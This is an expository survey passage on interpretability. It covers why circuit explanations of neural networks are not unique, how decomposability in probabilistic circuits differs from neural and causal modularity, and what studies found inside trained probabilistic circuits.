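More than one circuit may pass every test. For example, a network could calculate XOR, which equals 1 when exactly one of two inputs, A and B, is 1, in two ways. It could calculate "A or B" and "not both", then check that both results are true. Or it could calculate "A but not B" and "B but not A", then check whether either is true. The outputs are identical, but only the first method has a step that detects whether both inputs are 1.

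Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether standard tests can tell such explanations apart. They trained a network to compute XOR. It had only two hidden layers of three neurons each, so they could check every possible circuit. When they tested each circuit with the rest of the network removed, 85 circuits still got every answer right.

They then looked for ways to interpret the neurons in each circuit as logic gates. A neuron can fit more than one gate. For example, a neuron might output 0 when neither input is on, 0.5 when one is on and 1 when both are. It is an OR gate if 0.5 counts as "true" and an AND gate if 0.5 counts as "false". The circuits averaged 535.8 consistent interpretations each, or 45,543 in total.

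Another strategy, which Sutter and colleagues also studied, is to match the steps of a proposed algorithm to neurons and test the match by swapping the neurons' states between inputs. Méloux and colleagues tried two algorithms for XOR and found that both matched the same network perfectly, with 159 perfect matches in different places in the network.

The problem got worse in larger networks. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches with an algorithm rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had just one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had just one match. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates. This suggests that networks with less spare capacity have fewer alternative explanations.

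Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones. They couldn't check all of it, but its last few layers, which had only three neurons each, contained 3,209 valid circuits.

These totals probably exaggerate how different the explanations are. The circuit test doesn't penalise unnecessary connections, so two circuits that differ by one useless connection count separately. Restricting the explanations to logic gates has the opposite effect, because it leaves out other kinds, such as the finite-state machines that, as Barez and colleagues point out, researchers used in the 1990s to explain recurrent networks. The central result doesn't depend on the totals, because one network that perfectly fits two incompatible algorithms is enough to show that the test can't be used to choose between them. Probabilistic circuits raise a similar problem, but the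 rival circuits in the Rain and Umbrella example were separate models rather than explanations of one network.

Such a complete search isn't feasible in large networks, and circuits found in them can also be unstable. *Certified Circuits* (2026) reviews evidence that these circuits change substantially when researchers paraphrase the prompts that define a behaviour, and proposes a method with stability guarantees. Stability would make results easier to reproduce, but it wouldn't show that a circuit is the only valid one, since a stable method could return the same circuit each time even if many others fit equally well.

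### Can stricter tests narrow the choice?

Méloux and colleagues describe a pragmatic position on which an explanation doesn't have to be unique, as long as it helps people predict or control the network. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, for example, describe the world differently but make the same predictions. This position is reasonable when the competing explanations have the same implications for whatever people want to do with the network, but the explanations of the XOR network might not. Someone who wanted to disable the step that detects two active inputs would first need to know whether the network has such a step.

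Choosing the smallest circuit didn't single out one explanation in the XOR experiments. Méloux and colleagues also doubt that an explanation should be rejected because it uses one more neuron than a completely different one. They see more promise in requiring an explanation to cover all of the network's internal states and to justify anything it leaves out.

Adversarial ablation is a step in that direction. The XOR experiment tests a circuit by removing everything outside it at once. The six-subcomponent graph for "her" passed the same test but failed once an adversary could leave some of the other parts active. The LessWrong post argues that this failure casts doubt on the circuits found by most other methods, which don't use an adversary. The doubt is justified for small circuits tested only in isolation, although the evidence so far comes from a few prompts on one small model.

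A stricter test can rule out some explanations and still leave more than one. Suppose a network has two identical pathways, each sending a signal of 1, and its output is their sum, capped at 1. Either pathway is enough to give the right output, whatever an adversary does to the other. Both therefore pass the adversarial test, and choosing the smallest explanation doesn't decide between them because they are the same size.

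Repeated runs of adversarial parameter decomposition also give different results. Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed the same model five times from different random starting points and matched each subcomponent with the most similar one from another run. The average cosine similarity was 0.48 for write directions, 0.52 for read directions and 0.28 for complete subcomponents. Before training, these averages were 0.13, 0.13 and 0.01. The runs therefore agree much more than chance would predict, but far from completely.

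Ordinary single-layer transcoders agreed better between runs, at 0.81, even though they can reproduce a layer's output without computing it the way the model does. Agreement between runs therefore does not establish faithfulness. Bushnaq and colleagues think it quite possible that a network has a range of equally faithful decompositions rather than a single correct one.

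## Dividing the inputs and dividing the computation

Decomposability divides a model's variables. The children of a product node have disjoint scopes, so no two children share an input. Modularity in neural networks mostly divides the model's computation, and two modules may do different things with the same inputs.

Suppose a network receives two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and one neuron computes their sum while another computes their difference. The neurons have different functions, and ablating one leaves the other intact. But each depends on both numbers, so decomposability rules them out as children of the same product node. Conversely, Even₁₂ and Even₃₄ in the four-bit parity circuit have disjoint scopes but compute the same function, each on its own pair of bits.

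Whether two functions have disjoint inputs depends on the choice of variables. If a designer replaces x₁ and x₂ with u = x₁ + x₂ and v = x₁ − x₂, the sum depends only on u and the difference only on v. Subspace modularity is similar, except that researchers look for the new variables inside the network. A product node over u and v would require more than a change of variables, because it treats them as statistically independent within its branch.

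### Content and style in the same pixels

Dividing the inputs can fail to divide the functions when the inputs are images. Saha and colleagues define content as the identity, shape and layout of the objects in a picture, and style as its texture, colours and artistic rendering. Repainting a photograph of a dog in watercolour can change every pixel, and so can replacing the dog with a boat in the same style. Any division of the pixels puts some content and some style on both sides, so no partition of scopes can separate the two. Content and style nevertheless occupy separable directions in several vision models.

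A probabilistic circuit can still represent content and style, but it has to use sum nodes. If c is the content, s is the style and xᵢ is pixel i, one such circuit is

p(x) = Σ_c Σ_s p(c) p(s) Πᵢ p(xᵢ | c, s).

The circuit is decomposable because each product multiplies factors that depend on separate sets of pixels. Content and style are hidden choices that together select a branch, and no node below that choice represents content alone. The circuit needs a branch for every combination, so 800 scenes in 800 styles would take 640,000 branches. A network that adds a content vector to a style vector could represent the same combinations with 1,600 vectors.

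### Receptive fields and shared streams

Convolutional networks come closer to dividing their inputs. Each neuron takes input from a small window of the layer below, and the pixels that can affect it form its receptive field, which resembles a scope. Sharir and Shashua (2017), in *On the Expressive Power of Overlapping Architectures of Deep Learning*, call a network non-overlapping if its windows move by their full width at each step. Neurons at different positions in a layer then depend on disjoint sets of pixels. With eight pixels in a row and windows of two, the first layer has the receptive fields {1, 2}, {3, 4}, {5, 6} and {7, 8}, and the second has {1, 2, 3, 4} and {5, 6, 7, 8}. However, several neurons usually share each window, so one can detect an edge and another a colour in the same pixels.

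Most convolutional networks use at least some overlapping windows. If each window covers three pixels and moves one pixel at a time, neighbouring neurons in the first layer might take pixels 1–3 and 2–4 as input. Neighbouring neurons in the second layer would then depend on pixels 1–5 and 2–6, which share four pixels.

Sharir and Shashua studied what overlap adds to convolutional arithmetic circuits, which combine neighbouring values by multiplying them. In the non-overlapping version, the factors of each product depend on different pixels, as decomposability requires. An overlapping network can reproduce any non-overlapping one of the same general design by setting its extra weights to zero. But in some settings, even with only a small amount of overlap, almost every function that an overlapping network can represent would need an exponentially larger non-overlapping one.

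The proof compares the left and right halves of an image. In a non-overlapping network, the rank across this division can't exceed the number of channels in the next-to-last layer, while overlapping networks can reach much higher ranks. Experiments with standard convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 supported the result. But when the factors of a product share pixels, a single pass is no longer guaranteed to compute correct marginals.

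In a Transformer, the separation ends at the first attention layer. Before that layer, the vector at each position depends only on that position's token. In a model that predicts the next token, attention can use only the current and earlier positions, so after one layer the vector at position 3 can depend on tokens 1 to 3 and the vector at position 5 on tokens 1 to 5. The second set contains the first, so the two are not disjoint. All the attention heads and MLPs at a position also read from and add to the same residual stream, so we can infer little about a component's function from the tokens that can affect it.

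The ban on looking ahead is a structural guarantee, since it holds for every input. Vergari and colleagues describe a similar restriction in masked autoencoders, which omit connections so that the prediction of each variable depends only on variables earlier in a chosen order. This restriction makes the probability of a complete example easy to compute, but unlike decomposability and smoothness, it doesn't guarantee that an arbitrary marginal can be computed in one pass.

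### A probabilistic circuit as a multilayer perceptron

Vergari and colleagues make the comparison more exact by rewriting a sum-product network as a multilayer perceptron, a standard network of successive layers. An ordinary layer computes σ(Wx + b), where W contains the weights, b is a constant vector and σ is a nonlinear function such as the ReLU. The rewritten network has two kinds of layer:

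- A sum layer computes log(Wx). Its weights are nonnegative, and each row of W normally adds up to 1.
- A product layer computes exp(Px). Every entry of P is 0 or 1, and a 1 means that the node receives that input.

The product layer multiplies numbers by adding their logarithms, since the exponential of the sum equals the product. Suppose the bridge is jammed, the tunnel is clear and the weather is unobserved. In the rain branch of the traffic circuit, the inputs are 1, 0.8 and 0.4, with logarithms of about 0, −0.223 and −0.916. These add up to −1.139, and exp(−1.139) = 0.32. The same calculation gives 0.18 for the dry branch. The sum layer then computes log(0.5 × 0.32 + 0.5 × 0.18) = log 0.25, which matches the table.

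The rewritten network is sparse because most possible connections are missing, and it is labelled because every neuron has a scope. The circuit's rules become restrictions on the two matrices:

- If Pᵢⱼ = Pᵢₖ = 1 for two different inputs j and k, their scopes must be disjoint. This is decomposability.
- If Wᵢⱼ and Wᵢₖ are both positive, inputs j and k must have the same scope. This is smoothness.

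These rules would forbid most of an ordinary network. A typical first-layer neuron adds up many pixels with different weights, but a sum layer can't combine different pixels. As Zhao and colleagues note, only product nodes combine different variables, and the connections into those nodes have no adjustable weights. An edge detector that subtracts one pixel from its neighbour would also need a negative weight, which is forbidden by the probabilistic interpretation rather than by decomposability.

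The restrictions also limit what later layers can do. If every neuron in one layer depended on all 784 pixels of an image, no two neurons could feed the same product, and the remaining layers could only average them. Even on a small patch, a product couldn't combine a horizontal and a vertical edge detector to find a corner, because the two detectors use the same pixels. A residual connection would often break the smoothness rule, for example by adding a vector that depends only on token 5 to the output of an attention head that depends on tokens 1 to 5.

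The layers in the rewritten network have little meaning. Vergari and colleagues call the grouping of nodes into layers somewhat arbitrary, since a designer can split layers, or merge them into layers with sparser matrices, without changing the model. Under any grouping, each neuron keeps its scope label and still outputs a probability, a density, or the logarithm of one. Neurons in an ordinary perceptron usually have neither property.

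### Checking a graph and testing a network

Checking scopes covers every possible input and every setting of the weights, so training can't break decomposability as long as the graph stays the same. A neural module, by contrast, is a hypothesis that researchers usually support with ablations on a sample of inputs.

If removing a module never changes the answer to an unrelated task on 1,000 randomly chosen inputs, the true failure rate could still be about 0.3%, because a module with that rate would pass all 1,000 tests about 5% of the time (0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). The 0.3% figure applies only to inputs chosen in the same way. The result also depends on the type of ablation, as the small graph for "her" showed when an adversary controlled the rest of the model.

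The graph check is more certain than ablation but establishes less. It proves only that one child of a product node can't depend on another child's variables. It doesn't show what either child computes or why it matters, whereas ablation can directly show that a part matters for a particular ability. A claim that a sum node switches between workdays and holidays is as much a hypothesis as a claim about a neuron, and needs similar evidence.

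Neural networks also allow some exact checks. A program can calculate a neuron's receptive field, or confirm that no connections remain between two pruned modules. These checks can prove that a part doesn't depend on an input, but not that it does, because the effects of several paths from the input may cancel. Similarly, two circuit nodes can share a variable in their scopes even though the output of one of them doesn't change with that variable.

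### Independence and separate mechanisms

Causal modularity is the idea that someone can change one mechanism in a system while the others stay the same. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* explains the version developed by the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Each variable has an equation

Xᵢ = Fᵢ(Paᵢ, Uᵢ),

where Paᵢ contains its direct causes in the model and Uᵢ summarises all other influences. An intervention, written do(Xᵢ = x), replaces this equation with Xᵢ = x and leaves the rest alone.

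Intervening on a variable can differ from observing it. In the distribution over Rain and Umbrella, each has probability 0.5, and observing one raises the probability of the other to 0.82. Several causal models fit this distribution but imply different effects for interventions.

| Assumed causal graph | Probability of an umbrella if someone makes it rain | Probability of rain if someone hands out an umbrella |
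| --- | --- | --- |
| Rain causes umbrella use | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| Umbrella use causes rain | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| A hidden factor causes both | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The distribution gives no reason to prefer the first row, although it is the common-sense choice. A product node doesn't give one either, because it represents independence within a branch of the model's distribution and carries no information about which variables would change under an intervention.

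The two deterministic circuits for this distribution show the difference. One splits on Rain and the other on Umbrella, and both pass the scope check for decomposability. Suppose the person starts taking an umbrella on every rainy day, with no change in the weather or in what happens on dry days. In the circuit that splits on Rain, only the probability of an umbrella given rain changes, from 0.82 to 1. In the circuit that splits on Umbrella, the weight of the umbrella branch rises from 0.5 to 0.59, and the probability of rain changes from 0.82 to about 0.85 in that branch and from 0.18 to 0 in the other. This one change therefore affects one part of the first circuit and every adjustable part of the second.

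A smooth and decomposable circuit allows a limited kind of separate change. Replacing a node's distribution with another over the same variables that also sums to 1 never changes the marginal distribution of the variables outside the node's scope, because the node outputs 1 either way when the circuit sums over its variables. But such a replacement can give the wrong answer to a causal question. For example, setting every Rain input to "certain rain" leaves the probability of an umbrella at 0.5, even if rain makes people carry umbrellas.

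Papantonis and Belle (2020), in *Interventions and Counterfactuals in Tractable Probabilistic Models*, prove a corresponding result for sum-product networks converted into two-layer Bayesian networks. Because all the arrows start at hidden variables, intervening on any observed variables leaves the distribution of the others unchanged, as in the last row of the table. This is true even if the circuit is deterministic. The 2015 paper that introduced the conversion had suggested using it to study causal relationships. Their result rules this out, but it doesn't rule out every causal reading of a circuit.

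### Are causal systems always modular?

In *Modularity* (2001), the philosopher Nancy Cartwright questions whether real causal systems have to be modular. She distinguishes two versions of the idea. In the first, one can replace the law for a single effect without changing any of the other laws. In the second, every effect has a cause of its own that can vary without directly affecting anything else. Cartwright argues mainly against the second.

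One counterexample to modularity is a toaster whose lever is bolted to the rack that holds the bread. The lever's movement causes the rack's movement, but nothing can move the rack separately while the toaster is intact. A defender of modularity might count the bolts as the rack's own cause. Cartwright replies that this confuses the causes at work in the toaster with the reason the toaster works as it does. Another example is a device that works only in a vacuum, inside a seal that nobody can break without affecting every step. If modularity were essential to causation, either nobody could build such a device or its steps wouldn't cause one another.

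Cartwright accepts that modular systems are convenient to study, because an experimenter can vary one cause while holding the others fixed, but objects to treating this convenience as part of what causation means. The objection seems right for the toaster, though replacing the bolts with a motor would let the rack move separately in the modified toaster. The example is therefore a better argument against the version of modularity Cartwright targets than against the version about replacing laws.

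A related dispute concerns the link between modularity and statistical independence. Under the causal Markov condition, a variable is independent of everything except its effects, given its direct causes. Hausman and Woodward (1999), in *Independence, invariance and the causal Markov condition*, argue that anyone who thinks causes can be used to manipulate their effects is committed to this condition. Cartwright criticized the argument, and Hausman and Woodward (2004), in *Modularity and the Causal Markov Condition*, acknowledged gaps in it and restated it. Cartwright (2006), in *From metaphysics to method*, still considered the proof invalid.

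Hausman and Woodward argue from manipulable causes to independence. Even if they are right, the independence at a product node doesn't imply separate mechanisms, because the three causal stories about umbrellas show that the reverse inference fails.

Cartwright's examples matter less for the computation inside a trained model. A program can overwrite any neuron's activation without changing the function any other neuron computes, which is why ablation is possible, and it can do the same with the nodes of a probabilistic circuit. But these interventions show how the model computes its output, not how the variables affect one another in the world.

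### What causal circuits add

Researchers can use probabilistic circuits for causal inference if they supply the causal structure from outside the circuit. *Causal Neural Probabilistic Circuits* (Chen and Zhao, 2026) builds on earlier methods that compile a causal graph into a circuit. The circuit has a separate entry for each probability of a variable given its direct causes. To intervene on a variable, a program replaces that variable's entries with 1 and evaluates the circuit with the variable set to the chosen value.

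If the graph has an arrow from Rain to Umbrella, making it rain replaces the entry for rain, 0.5, with 1. The probability of an umbrella is then 1 × 0.82 = 0.82. Handing out an umbrella replaces the umbrella entries instead, so the probability of rain remains 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. Compiling a graph with the opposite arrow would swap the two results, although the circuit would still represent the same joint distribution. Each calculation takes time linear in the circuit's size, but the circuit is exponentially large in the worst case.

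Chen and Zhao combine such a circuit with a neural network that recognises attributes in an image. When an expert corrects one attribute, their model uses the circuit to update the attributes that depend on it, whereas most comparable models leave their other predictions unchanged. On five benchmarks, their model had at most a small advantage on ordinary test images but a substantial one on altered or unusual images. The circuit's causal calculations are exact if the graph is right and there are no hidden common causes, but combining them with the network's predictions is an approximation.

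A circuit learned from data, without a causal graph, is harder to use. Even when researchers know the graph, they may need a formula such as backdoor adjustment,

p(y | do(x)) = Σ_z p(z) p(y | x, z),

where z contains variables that account for the misleading part of the association between x and y. In the traffic example, weather plays this role. If weather is the only reason that jams on the two roads are related, deliberately causing a jam on the bridge leaves the probability of a tunnel jam at 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.35. Observing a bridge jam raises it to 0.5.

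Wang and Kwiatkowska prove in *Compositional Probabilistic and Causal Inference using Tractable Circuit Models* (2023) that this calculation is #P-hard for decomposable circuits, even if they are also smooth, structured and deterministic. The difficulty is dividing by p(x, z) after summing over the other variables. They solve it by requiring that, at every sum node with any of the variables in x and z in its scope, the values of x and z alone determine which branch can be active. Wang and colleagues later showed that some cases don't need structured decomposability.

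Wang and Kwiatkowska tested their method on samples of 1,000 examples from known Bayesian networks. With 202 variables in z, their method's error was 0.038, compared with 0.098 for counting examples. With only four variables, counting was much more accurate. On one network its error was 0.014, compared with 0.269 for their method. An exact calculation on a learned circuit can therefore give a poor causal estimate if the circuit fits the data badly.

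A better circuit also cannot always make up for missing causal information. *Causal Inference Using Tractable Circuits* explains that when a causal graph has hidden variables, circuits fitted to observed data can compute only identifiable effects, which are those that the graph and the data together determine.

The table compares decomposability with the two senses of modularity.

| | Decomposability | Modularity in neural networks | Causal modularity |
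| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What is separate | Variables under each product node | Functions, groups of neurons or directions | Mechanisms that determine variables |
| Can the parts share inputs? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Evidence | A check of scopes | Connection measurements and ablations | Experiments or causal assumptions |
| Coverage | Every input and every setting of the weights | Mostly the inputs and ablations tested | The interventions that leave other mechanisms intact |
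| Degree | Holds or fails | Usually graded | Holds or fails for a given set of mechanisms |
| Still unknown | What the parts mean | Whether the result extends to other inputs | Whether the assumed mechanisms are the real ones |

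## What researchers found inside trained probabilistic circuits

Anyone can look up a node's scope without running the circuit, but finding out what the node represents takes more work, and few researchers have tried. When Vergari and colleagues did so in 2018, they noted that people had used sum-product networks mostly as black boxes and compared them only by how well they fit the data.

### Pictures of individual nodes

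Vergari and colleagues trained circuits on five collections of small black-and-white images: rectangles, convex shapes, letters, handwritten digits, and silhouettes of objects from the Caltech-101 collection. They trained without labels, using a variant of LearnSPN that divides examples or variables into two groups at each split.

The largest circuit for the silhouettes has 53,121 edges and 2,340 different scopes. The table sorts its nodes by the number of pixels they cover.

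| Kind of node | Pixels in scope | Number | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Input | 1 | 47,656 | 89.7% |
| Sum or product, small | 2–3 | 3,777 | 7.1% |
| Sum or product, medium | 4–100 | 1,434 | 2.7% |
| Sum or product, large | over 100 | 255 | 0.5% |

In every circuit, at least 80% of the nodes covered one to three pixels. Most nodes are input nodes, which cover one pixel by design, so this figure is less informative than it seems. The 784 pixels have an average of about 61 input nodes each, one for each place where the circuit describes that pixel separately.

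Single pixels account for 784 of the scopes, which leaves 1,556 for the sum and product nodes. Since the circuit has 1,821 sum nodes, most of these 1,556 groups of pixels belong to just one sum node. Nobody could learn a short list of image regions and reuse it throughout the circuit, because the circuit groups pixels differently in nearly every context.

Vergari and colleagues used the size of a node's scope, meaning the number of pixels it covers, to judge how abstract its features were. Researchers often expect the later layers of a neural network to represent more abstract features, but depth was a poor guide in these circuits because nodes at the same depth could cover a few pixels or several hundred.

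To draw a node, they looked for the most probable values of the pixels in its scope and coloured all other pixels red. They used the fast method that replaces sums with maximums, which is only approximate for these circuits. For each of the letter, silhouette and digit datasets, they drew nine randomly chosen nodes from each of the three size ranges, 81 pictures in all.

Small scopes looked like blobs, and medium ones often traced recognisable parts of shapes, even though the learning program had no information about which pixels were neighbours. The largest scopes covered almost the whole image, so their outlines didn't pick out a part. The pictures drawn inside them resembled complete shapes with some background. These pictures were not exact copies of training images, but Vergari and colleagues considered the nodes with these scopes very specialised.

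The researchers themselves judged the shapes recognisable, and the 27 pictures for the silhouettes cover only 0.5% of that circuit's sum and product nodes. The most probable picture can also be a poor summary of a node. For example, if a node models 100 pixels as independent, each black with probability 0.6, its most probable picture is solid black, but a typical image sampled from it has about 40 white pixels.

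A second experiment relied less on visual inspection. The researchers gave the outputs of different groups of nodes to a simple linear classifier and measured how well it could recognise the labels. The table shows its accuracy for the largest circuits.

| Images | Original pixels | Small scopes | Medium scopes | Large scopes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rectangles | 69.3% | 88.7% | 98.5% | 93.9% |
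| Convex shapes | 53.5% | 70.5% | 77.2% | 83.3% |
| Letters | 75.6% | 87.2% | 89.3% | 88.2% |
| Silhouettes | 62.7% | 63.4% | 66.2% | 66.1% |
| Digits | 90.6% | 96.0% | 97.4% | 97.4% |

Small scopes did worst on every data set, although they were the most numerous in every data set except the rectangles. Large scopes didn't have recognisable outlines, but they did nearly as well as medium ones on three data sets and better on convex shapes. A node can therefore contain useful information about a label even when the node is hard for a person to interpret.

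*Tractable Representation Learning with Probabilistic Circuits*, a 2025 paper on using circuits to produce features for other programs, also points out that it is often unclear how to separate the representations in such earlier work from the structure of the particular circuit. If another learning program divided the same pixels differently, the pictures would show different parts.

### The feature behind one decision

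Liang and Van den Broeck (2019), in *Learning Logistic Circuits*, tried to explain individual decisions instead of individual nodes. Logistic circuits classify inputs without modelling the distribution of those inputs, but they are still decomposable and deterministic. Each input activates some of the links in the circuit, and the classifier adds up the weights on those links. In one example with four yes-or-no variables, the active weights are −5.8, 2.3, 3.9 and 1.5. They add up to 1.9, which a logistic function converts into a probability of 87%.

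Each link corresponds to a logical statement about the inputs, so a program can find the statement that contributed most to a decision. Liang and Van den Broeck marked the pixels in that statement for one image of a handwritten zero and one of a T-shirt. The contributions are exact, an advantage over explanations that only approximate a model. But the more accurate of their two digit classifiers had 182,000 parameters, and one statement may account for only a small part of the total.

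### Turning product nodes into rules

Karanam and colleagues wanted explanations in words. Their program, ExSPN, converts the product nodes of a trained circuit into rules of context-specific independence, such as "if a student doesn't write, then writing, studying and passing are independent". It works in five steps:

1. It converts the circuit into a standard smooth and decomposable form, which can square its size.
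2. It assigns training examples to product nodes. At each sum node, an example follows the branch that gives it the highest score, and at each product node it follows every child.
3. It removes the sum nodes. This leaves a tree in which each product node lists the groups into which it divides its variables. If several parents share a node, each gets its own copy.
4. It trains a small decision tree to predict which examples reach each product node, and uses the most important variables as a description of the context.
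5. It discards some of the results to make the tree shorter.

The fourth step is necessary because an exact description of a context can be exponentially long. For a plant data set with 70 yes-or-no variables, it might need 2⁷⁰ (about 10²¹) entries. A description based on the exact values in the examples would also be very sensitive to noise.

The final filter keeps a rule only if its context contains enough examples and its description has precision and recall of at least 0.7. Suppose 100 examples belong to a context, and the description selects 90 examples, 70 of which do belong. The precision is 70/90 ≈ 0.78 and the recall is 70/100 = 0.7, so the description passes, even though it misses 30 examples and wrongly includes 20.

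The table shows how many rules remained. LearnSPN sorts the examples into clusters as it builds a circuit, so ExSPN can either reuse those clusters or assign the examples after training, as in step 2.

| Data set | Product nodes | Rules kept, clusters from training | Rules kept, examples assigned later |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mushroom | 39 | 14 | 13 |
| Plants | 342 | 23 | 32 |
| Abalone | 194 | 4 | 8 |
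| Adult | 263 | 19 | 12 |
| Pregnancy study | 104 | 31 | 35 |

A list of 23 rules is much easier to read than a circuit with 342 product nodes, but it describes only part of the model, because the other 319 nodes still contribute to every probability the circuit calculates. The filter removes contexts that are rare or hard to describe, and those may be the ones a reader most needs to know about. The remaining rules aren't always simple. On Plants, they average about six conditions and divide about seven variables. The number of rules also depends on how the program assigns examples, which is a choice about the explanation and not a property of the circuit.

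Karanam and colleagues tested the rules on data from three small Bayesian networks whose true independences they knew. They counted a rule as correct if it matched the network for at least 80% of the examples in its context. By this measure, 10 of 12 rules were correct for the earthquake network, 10 of 12 for the cancer network, and 22 of 25 for the lung disease network.

These scores look less impressive if we count contexts, because all four contexts in the earthquake and cancer networks contain a false independence. The 12 earthquake rules come from only two contexts, one in which a burglar alarm rings and one in which it doesn't. In each, ExSPN reports that the other four variables are all independent, which gives six pairs. Five are right. The sixth, burglary and earthquake, is wrong because either can set off the alarm, so if it has rung, learning that there was an earthquake makes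 a burglary less likely. The cancer rules make the same mistake about pollution and smoking in both of their contexts.

One of the three errors in the lung disease network is also of this kind. Another rule wrongly treats smoking and bronchitis as independent. The test can't show whether such errors come from the circuit or from the way ExSPN describes it.

The clinician David Haas checked some of the rules for the pregnancy study. In the top two levels of the tree, body mass index was independent of the other variables among women without gestational diabetes, but depended on age, race and education among women with it. Haas confirmed these independences. This is useful evidence that an expert can judge such rules, but Haas co-authored the paper and had led the published description of the clinical study.

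The same group later worked in the opposite direction, adding expert knowledge to a circuit while training its parameters. In *A Unified Framework for Human-Allied Learning of Probabilistic Circuits* (2024), Karanam, Mathur and colleagues report that this performs better than learning from data alone. What the experts add has a known meaning, so nobody has to work it out afterwards, though the rest of the circuit may still be hard to interpret.

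### Hidden states in large circuits

Circuits have grown much larger since these studies. The largest image model in *Scaling Probabilistic Circuits via Monarch Matrices* has 16,384 hidden states. An ordinary matrix connecting two hidden variables of that size would have about 268 million weights, so the model uses a more compact matrix. Drawing nine nodes, or listing every product node as a rule, would reveal very little about such a model.

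In *Latent State Utilization in Probabilistic Circuits*, Shao and Liu (2026) measured how trained circuits use their hidden states. They studied hidden Chow–Liu trees, which replace each variable in a Chow–Liu tree with a hidden variable and attach the observed variable to it. The circuits modelled small patches of colour photographs. Each patch had 768 observed variables, and each hidden variable had between 16 and 2,048 states.

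Each hidden variable below the root separates the observed variables into two groups that are independent once its state is known. The groups can therefore depend on each other only through that variable, so if it has h states, their mutual information is at most log₂ h bits, or 11 bits for 2,048 states.

The trained circuits learned much less dependence than this limit allows. With 2,048 states, the limit is 11 bits, but the circuits learned an average of 3.62 bits, about as much as 12 equally common and perfectly distinguishable states could carry. Each doubling of the number of states raised the limit by 1 bit but the learned dependence by only 0.23 bits on average. Shao and Liu estimated that the average dependence in the images was at least 8.37 bits, so a lack of dependence in the data doesn't explain the shortfall.

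They explain the gap with an exact formula. If X and Y are the two groups and Z is the hidden variable, then

I(X; Y) = H(Z) − H(Z | X, Y) − [I(X; Z | Y) + I(Y; Z | X)].

H(Z) is high when the circuit uses many states about equally often. H(Z | X, Y) is the remaining uncertainty about the state given the whole image. The terms in brackets measure information about the state that comes from only one group. Suppose a circuit uses four states equally often, so H(Z) is 2 bits, and X always reveals the exact state. If Y reveals only which of two pairs the state belongs to, 1 bit comes from X alone, and the dependence is 2 − 0 − 1 = 1 bit. A state can thus have a definite role in describing one part of an image without adding to the dependence between the parts.

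Shao and Liu also followed one hidden variable with 256 states during training. Within 50 updates, the median uncertainty about an image's state fell from 3.14 to 1.23 nats, equivalent to going from about 23 equally likely states to between three and four. But the assignments kept changing, so many names given to the states early in training would soon have to be replaced. Only 23% of images had the same most probable state at steps 50 and 400, and 48% at steps 400 and 800. Among the fifth of images with the clearest assignments at step 400, 86% kept theirs.

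The roles also depend on how training starts. Shao and Liu prove that if all the states start out identical, standard training methods keep them identical, and the hidden variable never represents any dependence. The states need small initial differences to take on different roles, so there is no reason for a state in one trained circuit to match the state with the same number in another.

Shao and Liu used these measurements early in training to choose promising starting values, which improved the final fit at every size they tested. The measurements show how a circuit uses its states, but not what the states mean. Zhao and colleagues point out that circuits model interactions between variables "collectively through the global mixture structure", so even a good description of one state wouldn't explain a dependence. A reader has to compare the states with one another.

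### Circuits over attributes with names

In *Neural Probabilistic Circuits* (2025), Chen, Yu and colleagues avoid the problem of unnamed inputs by choosing variables that people already understand. A neural network first estimates attributes of an image, such as the colour, shape, symbol and text of a traffic sign. A probabilistic circuit then represents the joint distribution of these attributes and the class, such as "no entry". For an image x with attributes a₁, …, a_K, the probability of class y is

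P(y | x) = Σ P(y | a₁, …, a_K) × P(a₁ | x) × … × P(a_K | x),

where the sum covers every combination of attribute values. The circuit supplies the first factor and the neural network supplies the others.

One of their tasks is to add two handwritten digits. Suppose the network gives the first digit a probability of 0.9 of being a 7 and 0.1 of being a 2, and the second 0.6 of being a 4 and 0.4 of being a 9. Both 7 + 4 and 2 + 9 equal 11, so the probability of 11 is 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.58. The probability of 16, from 7 + 9, is 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36. A person can see that 11 is the most likely answer mainly because the network classified the digits as 7 and 4, and that classifying the second digit as a 9 would change the answer to 16.

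Chen and colleagues built the circuits in two ways. One version uses LearnSPN. The other has a product node for each human-written rule, such as "red, circular, with a slash, and no entry", so every product node has a plain meaning. A single sum node weights the rules by how often they occur.

They compared both with an ordinary neural network and three models that also predict concepts first but have no circuit. A concept bottleneck model predicts named concepts and combines them with a linear layer. A concept embedding model uses vectors whose individual numbers have no names instead of concept probabilities. A deep concept reasoner replaces the linear layer with logical rules learned from data. The table shows classification accuracy.

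| Model | Digit sums | Traffic signs | Faces | Animals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary neural network | 99.1% | 99.9% | 37.0% | 93.4% |
| Concept bottleneck | 98.6% | 99.8% | 16.6% | 82.3% |
| Concept embedding | 98.7% | 99.7% | 25.2% | 85.1% |
| Deep concept reasoner | 94.6% | 87.1% | 7.1% | 44.1% |
| Learned circuit | 99.2% | 99.9% | 33.7% | 87.3% |
| Circuit from written rules | 99.2% | 99.9% | 31.7% | 68.5% |

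The circuits did as well as the ordinary network on the two easy tasks but worse on the harder ones. For animals, the circuit in which every product node had a meaning was almost 19 percentage points less accurate than the learned circuit. Chen and colleagues suggest that its two layers were too simple for the many combinations of attributes, and acknowledge that LearnSPN may produce circuits with too many nodes.

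*Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Neural Probabilistic Circuits* (2025) keeps the same two parts but combines their outputs by class to make the predictions more robust to attacks.

### How much comes from the names

Most of the readability seems to come from the variables' names. In their comparison, Chen and colleagues classify the concept bottleneck model as interpretable although it has no circuit, and the concept embedding model as uninterpretable because its numbers lack meanings. The silhouette circuit, learned with a close relative of LearnSPN, obeys the same decomposability rule as the learned attribute circuits, but its variables are pixels, and people need pictures to guess what its nodes represent. The comparison with the attribute circuits isn't entirely fair, because they also have far fewer variables.

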